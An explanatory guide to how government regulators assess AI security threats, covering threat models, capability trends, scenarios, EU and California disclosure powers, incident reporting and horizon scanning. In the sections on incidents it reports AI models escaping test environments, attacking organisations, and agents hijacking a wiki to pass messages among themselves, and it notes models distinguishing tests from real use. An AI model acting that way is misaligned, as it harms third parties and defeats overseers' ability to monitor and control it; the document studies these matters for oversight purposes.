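# How government regulators assess the security threats of advanced AI: scanning, trends and scenarios

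## What a threat, scenario and trend assessment contains

In a threat assessment of advanced AI, a public body describes how people could use AI to cause harm, how AI systems could fail or slip out of their operators' control, and how those dangers will probably change over the next few years. A full assessment describes particular threats, measures trends and builds scenarios, though many published documents do only one or two of these. In Britain the main producers are the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ; the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models; and the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which helps departments plan for the long term. In the United States the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, publishes technology assessments. Regulators of energy, water or finance read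 all of these and sometimes have to write their own.

### One question, several kinds of evidence

An electricity network regulator that must decide whether to order new security measures might ask whether AI-enabled attacks could disable an operator within two years.

An assessment might start from a signal, meaning a single piece of evidence (such as an incident or a test result) that may indicate change. The UK and the EU blamed Russia's FSB security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025. The attack could have cut power to 500,000 people if it had worked, according to the NCSC's annual review, as summarised in Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026). For the regulator, this is evidence about intent and targets but not about AI, because Constantin's account doesn't connect AI with the attack. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes two incidents that clearly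 involve AI, but it mentions no power company in either and took both from industry reporting. In February 2026 an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign with stolen passwords, and an investigation in June found attackers using AI agents to test malware against security products.

A threat model puts these pieces in order by describing who could cause a harm, by what steps, against what target, and where AI changes the result. For the grid operator, one model might begin with a ransomware group, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. The group finds a flaw in an internet-facing system, takes over a valid account, moves from the office network to the machines that control supply, and locks those too. The early steps are based on data. In the NCSC's figures, as Constantin reported them, 88% of incidents at large organisations began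 with public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote services. To assess the later move from office computers to control machines, the regulator needs the operator's own engineers. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) quoted in advance a speech by the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, on what AI changes. He expected a steep rise in incidents because attackers can now find and exploit old, long-tolerated weaknesses in bulk, not because AI has produced new methods. If he is right, AI matters most at the first step of the model, and the regulator's most useful order may be to patch those weaknesses.

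A trend is a measured change over time, with a direction and a rate. One trend relevant to this threat model is the growth in the length of cyber tasks that AI models can finish unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its November 2025 estimate of every eight months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). This gives the regulator some idea of how fast AI is making the skilled parts of an attack available to unskilled people.

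A scenario is a coherent account of one plausible future. Planners use it to test plans and do not offer it as a prediction. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five scenarios, including one in which AI progress slows but security measures still struggle to contain many harms. An operator that expects slower progress to give it more time could test its plans against that scenario.

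The last part of an assessment is a judgement of likelihood. The NCSC considers it "highly likely", which means 80–90% on the scale that British analysts use, that a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware will hit critical UK infrastructure by 2028. This only partly answers the regulator's question, because it covers all of the country's critical infrastructure and the regulator asked about one operator. It also includes attacks that don't disable anything, and it leaves out attacks without ransomware, which a hostile state might use to cut the power. The probability that the regulator needs may be much lower than 80%, and somebody has to estimate it separately.

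### Terms that readers often confuse

A threat is a possible harm that comes from an actor with intent. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A network company that gives an AI system control of its switching runs the risk that the system will make a bad error, but that error would not be a threat because no actor intended it. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* similarly defines a threat as "a malicious risk involving an actor with intent", but it defines risk only as exposure to detrimental impacts, without mentioning probability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk by both probability and severity, and uses "hazard" for any event or activity that could cause harm.

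The distinction is harder to apply to loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Some assessments call this a threat, as though the system were an actor with intent, while others class it as a malfunction. Bengio and colleagues class it as a malfunction and define it more narrowly, as a situation in which nobody has a clear path to regaining control. An escape that engineers end within an hour might meet the first definition but not the second. Definitions of "systemic risk" differ even more. Bengio and colleagues use the term for risks that arise as AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, while the EU's AI Act uses it for risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. A regulator that copies a sentence containing one of these terms from one document into another can therefore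 change its meaning.

A trend describes what analysts have already measured. To turn it into a forecast of what will happen, they must assume that its causes will persist. The forecast also depends heavily on which trend they choose. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete doubles every eight months, it grows eightfold over the regulator's two years; if it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 34-fold. Both rates came from the UK AI Security Institute within a few months of each other. Two later models exceeded both, and the institute could not tell whether a faster trend had begun. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first public summary of its tests, warned readers not to take the results as a forecast.

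A forecast carries a probability and a date, so people can check it afterwards, while a scenario has neither. The Government Office for Science declined to estimate how likely its five scenarios are. It could not simply have divided 100% among them, because it designed them to overlap, and the real future may contain parts of several or move from one to another. It also distinguishes risk from uncertainty, and says that more data or calculation cannot resolve uncertainty. That seems too strong as a general rule, because the Office lists the speed of AI progress as a critical uncertainty, and Bengio and colleagues present capability forecasts alongside scenarios for it.

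The most damaging confusion is probably between capability and harm. Capability is what a model can do, usually in a test, while harm is what happens to people, which also depends on an attacker's motives, the defences, money and luck. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledged that its evaluations do not capture everything that determines real-world impact. In the NCSC's year to August 2026, when models were already completing cyber tasks at expert level, most successful attacks still relied on known flaws, stolen credentials and tricking people, as Constantin reported. A modest test result does not prove safety either. Bengio and colleagues found that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so a dangerous capability might not show up before release.

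### Models, agents and uplift

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that is among them when a regulator begins an assessment may have been overtaken by the time the assessment is published.

An AI model is the trained program. An AI system combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can, with little or no human oversight, make plans, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files or delegating work to other agents. Developers often build an agent by putting software called a scaffold around a model, which lets it use tools and break a task into parts. A test of the model alone can therefore understate what it will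 do with a better scaffold.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run. Open-source models are a narrower group, whose developers also release such things as code and training data on terms that let people study and change them. Open-weight models matter to regulators mainly because developers cannot recall them after release. Users can also strip out their safeguards more easily, and nobody monitors what users do with them on their own machines. In December 2025, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Based on that estimate, regulators looking two years ahead should assume that today's frontier capabilities will be available to anyone with adequate hardware well before the period ends.

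A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute uses several sorts:

- sets of questions and puzzles that a computer marks
- long written tasks, such as a laboratory protocol
- simulated networks that an agent has to break into
- sessions in which human specialists try to defeat a model's safeguards

None of these directly measures uplift, which is how much AI increases an actor's ability to cause harm beyond what the actor could do without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that researchers on human performance use the word more neutrally, for any measurable gain from access to AI. Readers therefore have to check which sense an author intends.

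An uplift study compares people who use the AI with a baseline group, which often has only the internet. In one AISI study, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. This does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded, because odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), odds 4.7 times as high would mean about 54% in the AI group, which is a large effect but only 2.7 times as many people. The participants did not carry out their protocols in a laboratory.

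The remaining terms belong to the method more than to the technology.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Horizon scanning | The systematic search for early signs of change that could matter to an organisation |
| Time horizon | The length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a stated success rate |
| Critical uncertainty | A factor that matters greatly to the future and whose outcome is very uncertain |
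| Key judgement | A main conclusion of an assessment, with a probability term and a date |
| Probability yardstick | The UK intelligence scale that ties terms such as "highly likely" to ranges of probability |
| Expert elicitation | A structured procedure for obtaining numerical estimates from experts |
| Indicator | Something analysts measure regularly because a change in it would alter a judgement |
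| Signpost | A value or event, fixed in advance, that triggers a review or an action |

### The main types of published assessment

An intelligence assessment gives key judgements about what hostile actors can and will do. The current British one on this subject, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, looks about two years ahead, to 2028, as did its May 2025 predecessor, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The NCSC combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and open sources, so it can judge what a foreign state wants, which tests of a model can't show. But an outside regulator may not be able to inspect the classified part, and can hardly cite it in a published decision.

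An evaluation-based trends report shows what models can do and how quickly that is changing. AISI's report draws on two years of evaluating more than 30 systems. The institute set out to show broad trends rather than compare particular models or developers, so a regulator will find little in the report to use against a specific company.

A regulator can use a foresight scenario report, such as the one from GO-Science, to find the conditions under which a rule would stop working, but not to judge how likely those conditions are. GO-Science also left UK government intervention out of its scenarios so that departments could test their own policies against them. A reader who treats the scenarios as forecasts will therefore expect too little government action.

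The audit-office technology assessment, which GAO produces, surveys a technology and the measures available to policymakers. For its report on cybersecurity, GAO reviewed literature and agency documents, interviewed people in government, universities and industry, and held a meeting of experts over several days. The report offers 16 policy options, which it calls a menu, and leaves the choice to others. It also found that there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing how good generative AI is at cyber attack or defence, which should concern anyone who relies on trends reports.

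The scientific synthesis gathers existing research and identifies gaps in it. More than 100 experts contributed to the synthesis by Bengio and colleagues, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It is useful for learning which claims have solid evidence behind them, but it makes no specific policy recommendations. It is also slow by the standards of the field. It uses evidence from before December 2025, so it does not include AISI's faster doubling estimate of February 2026.

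### How a regulator's position differs

Developers know the most about the models because they hold the weights, the usage records and the results of their own tests, and have the computing power to run more tests. But Bengio and colleagues note that developers also have incentives to withhold important information. A developer deciding on a release can reasonably ask about marginal risk, which is how much the model adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. The electricity regulator must also consider the combined risk, because its operators face every model at once and a series of releases that each add a little risk may together add a lot.

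An intelligence body knows more about adversaries than about models, and its job is to advise, so it does not have to defend orders in court. A regulator has legal powers that the other two lack, to demand documents or impose requirements, but it must justify its use of them in public and defend its orders in court. It often lacks access to the models, the computers to test them on, or enough specialist staff. The UK government conceded in its assessment to 2025 that governments would "highly likely" lack full insight into private-sector progress.

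Britain divides this work between the AI Security Institute (AISI) and regulators. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a factsheet on the trends report, says that AISI tests models before and after release and works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, while regulators respond to how people use AI in real settings. An energy regulator can make an operator fix its defences but may have no power over the company that built the model. The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, can demand information from developers but does not run a power grid's defences.

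Timing is hard for all of them, and hardest for the body that issues the order. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. A regulator cannot avoid this dilemma, but it can be open about which evidence it had and what would change its mind.

The assessment team first decides what question to answer, what period to cover and which decision the answer will inform. It then gathers the information it can get by law or by agreement. It scans for early signals, checks them and describes the threats they point to. It measures trends in capability and harm, and builds scenarios for questions the trends leave open. It judges how likely and how severe each threat is only after completing these steps. After publication, the team keeps the assessment current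 and scores its earlier judgements against what happened, while the regulator decides what to require and of whom.

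## Setting the scope and obtaining the information

Before starting its analysis, the team writing an assessment has to know whose decision the assessment will inform. Suppose the head of the electricity regulator must decide by next summer whether to order network companies to install new security measures. The team then knows when to finish, which companies to study and roughly how sure it has to be. The required certainty depends partly on the risk that a company will challenge the order in court. If nobody can name a decision that the assessment could change, the regulator would do better to read what others have already published.

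### Choosing harms, sectors and exclusions

A definition of harm can leave out a great deal. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, deals with "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition also requires the model to do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

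A blackout that injured 40 people and did $900 million of damage would fall below both thresholds. A long run of smaller blackouts would too, because the law does not add incidents together. A ransomware group that used AI to find flaws but directed the attack itself might fall outside the definition, however much damage it did, because people were overseeing the model. SB 53 also excludes information that people could find in much the same form without a foundation model, so it covers only what AI adds. These limits suit a law aimed at a few large developers, but an energy regulator that copied them would leave out most of the attacks it worries about.

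Network companies depend on telecoms firms and software suppliers that an energy regulator doesn't supervise, and an attacker may go through either. The team can include them in the analysis even though the regulator can't give them orders. It could reasonably exclude the growth in electricity demand from data centres, which is a problem for the grid but has little to do with attacks. Each exclusion needs a stated reason and, if possible, the name of whoever covers the matter instead. Some exclusions come from the law. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that people use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the consolidated text that the law firm Osborne Clarke published as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A team that relied only on information gathered under the Act would learn little about those systems.

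The official who will make the decision should approve the assessment's question at the start, and a senior analyst who isn't responsible for the decision should approve the judgements at the end. If one person approves both, they can have the judgements changed to fit a decision they have already made. A small regulator may have to borrow the analyst from another body.

The scope also needs a review date. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and requires California's Department of Technology to review that definition by January 2027 and every year after that.

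### Two years or five

Much of the case for looking two years ahead, as the NCSC does, instead of five is that uncertainty about growth rates compounds. At the two rates AISI estimated, the length of cyber tasks would grow eightfold or 34-fold over two years, and about 180-fold or nearly 7,000-fold over five. The higher estimate is about four times the lower after two years and nearly 40 times after five, and nobody knows whether either rate would last that long. A two-year assessment can also rest largely on models, flaws and defences that engineers can inspect today, and people can check it while the officials who wrote it are still in their jobs.

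But two years is a short time for a power network. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, sets network companies' allowances for five-year periods, and control equipment often stays in service for much longer. A regulator that looked only to 2028 might approve equipment that can withstand that year's attacks but cannot be upgraded to withstand those of 2031. The longer view also lets the team consider slow changes that a two-year assessment would leave out, such as the replacement of old control systems or a new law on AI developers.

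A probability for 2031 would mean very little, so the electricity regulator could ask for probabilities for the first two years and scenarios for the three after that. It could also write its order so that it can tighten the requirements later.

### A question that someone can answer

The regulator might put its question to the team in either of these ways:

| Badly formed | Well formed |
|---|---|
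| How serious a threat does AI pose to the electricity network in the coming years? | How likely is it that, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, a cyber attack will cut power to at least 50,000 customers of a British network company for six hours or more, if companies add no defences beyond those they have already promised? How much would the new measures reduce that probability? |

Nobody could ever show that an answer to the badly formed question was wrong. "Serious" has no measure, "threat" might or might not include an AI system's own errors, and "the coming years" have no end. The well-formed version fixes a harm, a size, a place, a period and an assumption about defences, and then asks about the decision itself. (The numbers are invented. A real regulator could take them from its own rules on outages.)

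The well-formed question doesn't mention AI because the new measures would be worth having against any attacker, whatever their methods. After a blackout, investigators may also be unable to tell whether the attackers used AI, especially if they ran an open-weight model on their own machines. The analysis treats AI as a reason the probability may be rising. A regulator with power over AI developers would have to include AI in the question, because it needs to know what the models added.

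### What the EU AI Office can demand

The electricity regulator can get incident records from network companies, but AI developers' records are harder to get. The EU has given itself wide powers to obtain them and has been able to enforce those powers since 2 August 2026.

*Article 91* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation the Act requires it to draw up, or for any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. The Commission can't use this power simply to collect material for a trends report, because the request must serve to check compliance. That limit may matter little in practice, since checking compliance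 includes checking whether providers of the most powerful models have assessed and reduced systemic risks, as the Act requires.

*Article 92*, also in the European Commission's edition, lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Office may do this if it can't tell from the documents whether the company complies, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU. The second ground is more useful for a threat assessment because nobody has to suspect a breach of the rules.

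The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to ask for the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, and to inspect and change the system's state while they work with the model. They can have every level of access that the company's employees have. The Commission can also require the company to stop logging what the evaluators do. Otherwise the company could learn the test questions and train its next model to do well on them.

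The Act's scientific panel advises the AI Office. It can also warn the office of systemic risks, as the Future of Life Institute explained in *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). A "qualified alert" from the panel is one of the grounds for an evaluation, and the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a company. Most members are academics, and all have signed confidentiality declarations. On 9 October 2026 the Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself.

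The AI Office's first requests suggest that a team seeking information by this route should allow months for it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026), as summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), reported that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Office's requests in October covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and preparing formal investigations,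 according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Incidents that developers have to report

The AI Office can only ask about events it has heard of, so the Act also obliges providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice adds deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories also promise to track and document relevant information throughout a model's life, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

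The wiki case exposed several gaps in this system. OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language site for two months, wrote about 18,000 posts and used it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this before OpenAI or the AI Office did. OpenAI later filed a report, but the Commission would not say when, so outsiders can't judge whether the company met the standard. Nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, and The Next Web pointed out that an event without harm has no obvious reporting deadline. Such events may be the most valuable for a threat assessment, because they give warning before anyone gets hurt. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission acknowledged another case, in which OpenAI had not reported a May incident where its models escaped testing and interacted with the software service RubyGems.

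The electricity regulator would also find that the Act counts disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident only when it is "serious and irreversible". Engineers can reverse most blackouts, so a blackout might count only if it also seriously harmed health, property or the environment. The Hugging Face break-in is an easier case. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that it was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

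### The dispute over internal testing

OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that it never released. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such a model. One exemption, in the text that Osborne Clarke published, excludes models that a company built and uses only for scientific research. Another excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

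The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) supports a broad reading of the law, in which the exemption for scientific research arguably covers only models that companies train and use internally for research alone. A company that also used the model to write code for its products might then lose the exemption. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope. However, the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market, and that lawyers have no clear consensus about models still in testing.

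The Commission's position looks stronger for a model that the company later sells than for one that never leaves the laboratory. Under the Act, a company's own use of an AI system counts as putting it into service only if that use is in the EU, and an American developer might do all its testing in the United States. The rule on real-world testing might help the Commission, since a model that reaches the internet is acting on the real world. But a court could decide that the rule covers only tests that a company planned to run in the real world.

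Until somebody settles this, an assessment team shouldn't base a key judgement on facts about unreleased models that it could get only by compelling disclosure. The team loses important evidence as a result, because today's unreleased models are the best guide to what attackers may be using in a year.

### Reports to California's Office of Emergency Services

California's law avoids part of this problem because it expressly covers internal use. A large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

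Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, and any death or injury after someone accesses a model's weights without permission or a developer loses control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. If an agent broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone, the developer would probably have to report it only if the agent had deceived the developer in this way.

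Regulators can also get information from employees. Under SB 53, developers may not stop their safety staff from telling the state's Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public.

The Office of Emergency Services receives developers' own accounts, and the law gives it no power to test a model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The state may pass incident reports to its legislature and governor, to state agencies and to the federal government. British and European regulators aren't on that list, so they will have to rely on an anonymised annual summary, which the Office must produce from 2027.

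### Voluntary access in Britain

Britain has no counterpart to either law, so AISI tests models with developers' permission. This includes testing before release, the period that the EU's lawyers are arguing about. A company may show more to a body that can't fine it, but the company can also attach conditions to access, delay it or withdraw it.

Until August 2026, the EU also relied on developers' goodwill. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic faced continued pressure to open its Claude Mythos model to EU institutions. Anthropic declined a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, but Pisonero Hernández reported that it did offer ENISA access to the model. The information the EU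 could obtain therefore depended on each company's choice. A British regulator that uses AISI's results should ask which models AISI tested, when, and what the developer would not let it do.

### Buying expertise

Legal access is of little use without people who can test a model and make sense of the results. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers were about to begin, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It had already gone to the market for help. In its tender notice *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), reference EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032, the European Commission divided the work into six lots, which the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* valued at €9.08 million in total. Five lots each cover one kind of risk:

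- CBRN weapons
- cyber offence
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks

The sixth pays for software, cloud infrastructure and methods to test AI agents on complex tasks.

For each kind of risk, the contractors hold workshops with the AI Office and produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds to guide the evaluations. Doing this first is sensible because a team that starts from existing tests may measure the attack steps that are easy to test and miss the ones that matter. The contractors then build new tests that stay private to the Commission and fit existing public tests into the same framework. They also write a standard procedure and reporting template for assessing the risk. When needed, the Commission can also order uplift studies and red-teaming, in which specialists attack a model's safeguards. Regular briefings cover new models, incidents, safeguards and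 techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

The CBRN contract went to a consortium led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, FAR.AI (2026) named its partners as SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on governance and risk modelling. Three subcontractors provide threat modelling (GovAI), knowledge of CBRN threats (Nemesys Insights) and evaluation engineering (Equistamp). The work will last three years.

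There is a good case for buying help in this way. Few civil servants know both how people make biological weapons and how to test a language model, and those who do could earn more elsewhere. According to the same newsletter, Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, has warned that member states are short of money and are losing technical experts to better-paying companies. Buying help is also faster than recruiting. FAR.AI announced its selection in February 2026, six months before the enforcement powers began, whereas the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised about 40 contract posts for 2027, including some for experts in forecasting, horizon scanning and scenario analysis. Those posts depend on the budget, and the first contract lasts only a year. The AI Office still needs some of these experts on its own staff to judge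 whether a contractor's risk model is any good.

### Dependence on developers and a small pool of contractors

Even with its powers, the EU depends heavily on developers for information. Companies write the documents it requests, and their incident reports cover only what they noticed and decided to report. The threat of a fine discourages lying, but companies can't hand over records of things nobody looked for. The Commission can gather its own evidence by running an evaluation, but only about the model it chose to test. A regulator that can't run evaluations can at least mark which of its judgements rest on a developer's word alone and give them less weight.

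The pool of contractors is also small. In October 2025, DSIT, the ministry that houses AISI, gave SaferAI a £63,542.92 contract to review AISI's methods for assessing risk (DSIT, 2025). It received one tender and awarded the contract without a competition, citing "absence of competition for technical reasons". SaferAI now also helps to build the EU's CBRN risk model, and FAR.AI does red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. None of this suggests bad work, and shared methods would make British and European results easier to compare. But if AISI and the AI Office later reach the same conclusion, readers can't treat the two findings as independent without checking how much of the method came from the same people.

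The rules on independence deal mainly with experts' ties to AI companies. When the Commission appoints experts to evaluate a model, the implementing regulation requires it to consider those ties, including any contracts over at least the previous 12 months, and whether it has appointed the experts before. The regulation does not mention work for other governments. In June 2026, the AI Office was still seeking views on how much independence outside evaluators hired by developers should have, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

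Secrecy makes all this harder to check, because outside scientists can't find mistakes in a test they have never seen. But publishing a test of bioweapons knowledge would help people who want to make such weapons, and developers could train their models on the questions. Even so, the Commission may not be able to keep everything secret. If it moves to fine a company, the company can see the documents that the preliminary findings mention, with confidential parts blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the full versions, under strict terms. A regulator that plans to rely on a secret test should therefore have independent scientists check it beforehand, under the same promise of confidentiality.

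## Scanning for early signals and checking them

Legal powers and contracts give a team only part of the information it needs. Most of the rest is public but badly sorted. In a month, the electricity regulator's team might collect 1,000 items, such as incident reports, research papers, company announcements and news stories, of which perhaps ten bear on whether an attacker could cut the power. Horizon scanning is a way to find those ten without studying all 1,000. It should also leave a record showing others what the team discarded.

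### The collection plan and the log

The team begins by splitting its question into smaller ones and listing which sources to watch for each, how often, and who will do it. For a blackout, one smaller question is whether hostile states are trying to get into network companies' systems. The companies' incident records and the NCSC's alerts help answer that, while AI developers' publications mostly don't. Another question is whether AI agents can get from an office network to the machines that control supply, which the team would check in evaluators' reports. The team can stop reading any source that helps with none of the questions, and should state in the assessment which questions have no source.

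The plan also lists search terms, which go out of date. For example, US agencies now often write "SI", for super intelligence, where most people write "AI". In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned of discoveries by "frontier SI companies" that affect cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves where it came from. A team that searched only for "AI" could have missed this important warning.

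Analysts log each item that might matter, with the date of the event, the date of publication, the question it bears on and who reported it first. They then merge duplicates. The company disclosures, news stories and official letters about July's break-in at Hugging Face, for instance, all belong in one entry. Five newspapers that quote the same press release count as one source, so analysts have to trace each report back to its origin. They can also mistakenly merge separate events that look alike.

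### Grading the source and the claim separately

Intelligence analysts in NATO countries have long used the Admiralty code, which gives each report a letter and a number. The letter rates the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F if analysts can't judge it. The number rates the claim from 1 (confirmed by independent sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 if analysts can't judge it.

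Analysts grade a source separately from its claim, because reliable sources sometimes pass on mistakes and unreliable ones are sometimes right. If an anonymous forum post contains code that supposedly opens a certain make of substation controller, the source gets an F, meaning its reliability can't be judged. If an engineer then runs the code on a spare controller and it works, the claim gets a 1, meaning it is confirmed. A team that gave each report a single grade for trustworthiness would probably have ignored the post.

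Analysts should grade each claim in a document separately, because some may be more reliable than others. For example, a developer knows first-hand what its model did in a test, but it can only guess whether a foreign laboratory has a model that can do the same.

### Triage

The team next decides what deserves attention first. These five criteria would suit the electricity regulator:

| Criterion | Question for the analyst | What the answer decides |
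|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Does this change anything already in the log? | Whether to open a new entry or add to an old one |
| Credibility | What are the two grades? | Whether to check the claim first or start analysing it |
| Severity | If it were true, could it cut power to many people? | How senior the person who sees it should be |
| Time left to act | How long would companies need to respond, and how long might they have? | How soon someone must look at it |
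| Relevance to powers | Could the regulator order anything that would help? | Whether to keep it or pass it to another body |

The team should handle a rumour about a devastating attack differently from a well-documented nuisance. The rumour needs a quick check the same day, perhaps a phone call to the NCSC, while the nuisance can wait for the monthly meeting. Scoring each criterion from one to five and adding up the scores would hide this difference, because the two would get about the same total.

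The analyst then assigns each surviving item to a threat model and to a step in that model, such as the attacker's move from the office network to the control machines. Some items will fit no model. The team should keep these together and reread them now and then, because several similar ones may mean that a model is missing.

For everything else, the analyst writes down why the team dropped it. "Affects a controller that no British company uses" is more useful than "irrelevant" because a colleague can later check it and reverse the decision if a British company buys one.

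### What each kind of source leaves out

| Source | What it offers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Incident databases and mandatory reports | Real events, with dates and victims | Attacks that nobody noticed, and near misses that fall below the reporting threshold |
| Developers' system cards (accounts of a model's tests and safeguards, published with it) | Early figures on what a new model can do | Most unreleased models, and tests that the company didn't run or didn't publish |
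| Evaluators' reports | Results from people who didn't build the model | Models that developers didn't open to them, and attackers' actual behaviour |
| Research papers | Methods that other people can check | Very recent events, and work that companies or states keep secret |
| Threat intelligence from security vendors | Attackers' current tools and habits | Much of what happens to organisations that aren't customers |
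| Expert workshops | Connections that nobody has written down | Subjects that nobody in the room knows well |
| Whistleblowers | Facts that a company would rather hide | Whatever the person's own job didn't let them see |

Security vendors earn more when customers are worried, so an analyst should check the evidence for how a vendor describes a threat. Whistleblowers come forward rarely and unpredictably, so a regulator needs a safe way for them to report before the first one comes forward.

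Unreleased models are the worst gap, because most system cards and many evaluators' reports don't cover them. An outside regulator may learn of them only through a developer's announcement, a legally required report, an employee or a better-informed government agency. More sources of the same kind won't close that gap, so the team should choose sources with different weaknesses.

### Two published scans

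CRANE, a publicly funded network of British cybersecurity researchers, ran a scan from September 2025 to May 2026 to identify the technologies that would matter most to cybersecurity in five to ten years, mainly so that it could decide what research to fund. It published the results through the University of Oxford as *Technology Trends and Horizon-Scanning Report 1* (Joinson, Ryan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers listed more than 80 technologies from sources such as the consultancy Gartner's annual "hype cycle", the research agencies DARPA and ARIA, government papers and patent analysis. After talking to officials, they cut the list to 63 by merging some technologies, rejecting others that had no obvious connection with cybersecurity, and moving those that were too far off to a watch list.

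The researchers then ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions in successive rounds. In the first round, 44 people, nearly all academics, ranked the technologies within each group. The 32 that ranked highest went to a second round, where 26 people scored each for how much new research it needed and how far adversaries could exploit it. AI agents, AI-written software, driverless cars, brain implants and internet voting were among those that scored high on both. Two workshops, with 21 and 19 participants, explored the technologies' possible consequences. The main research gaps that emerged included how to verify AI-generated content and how to secure systems that keep changing after installation.

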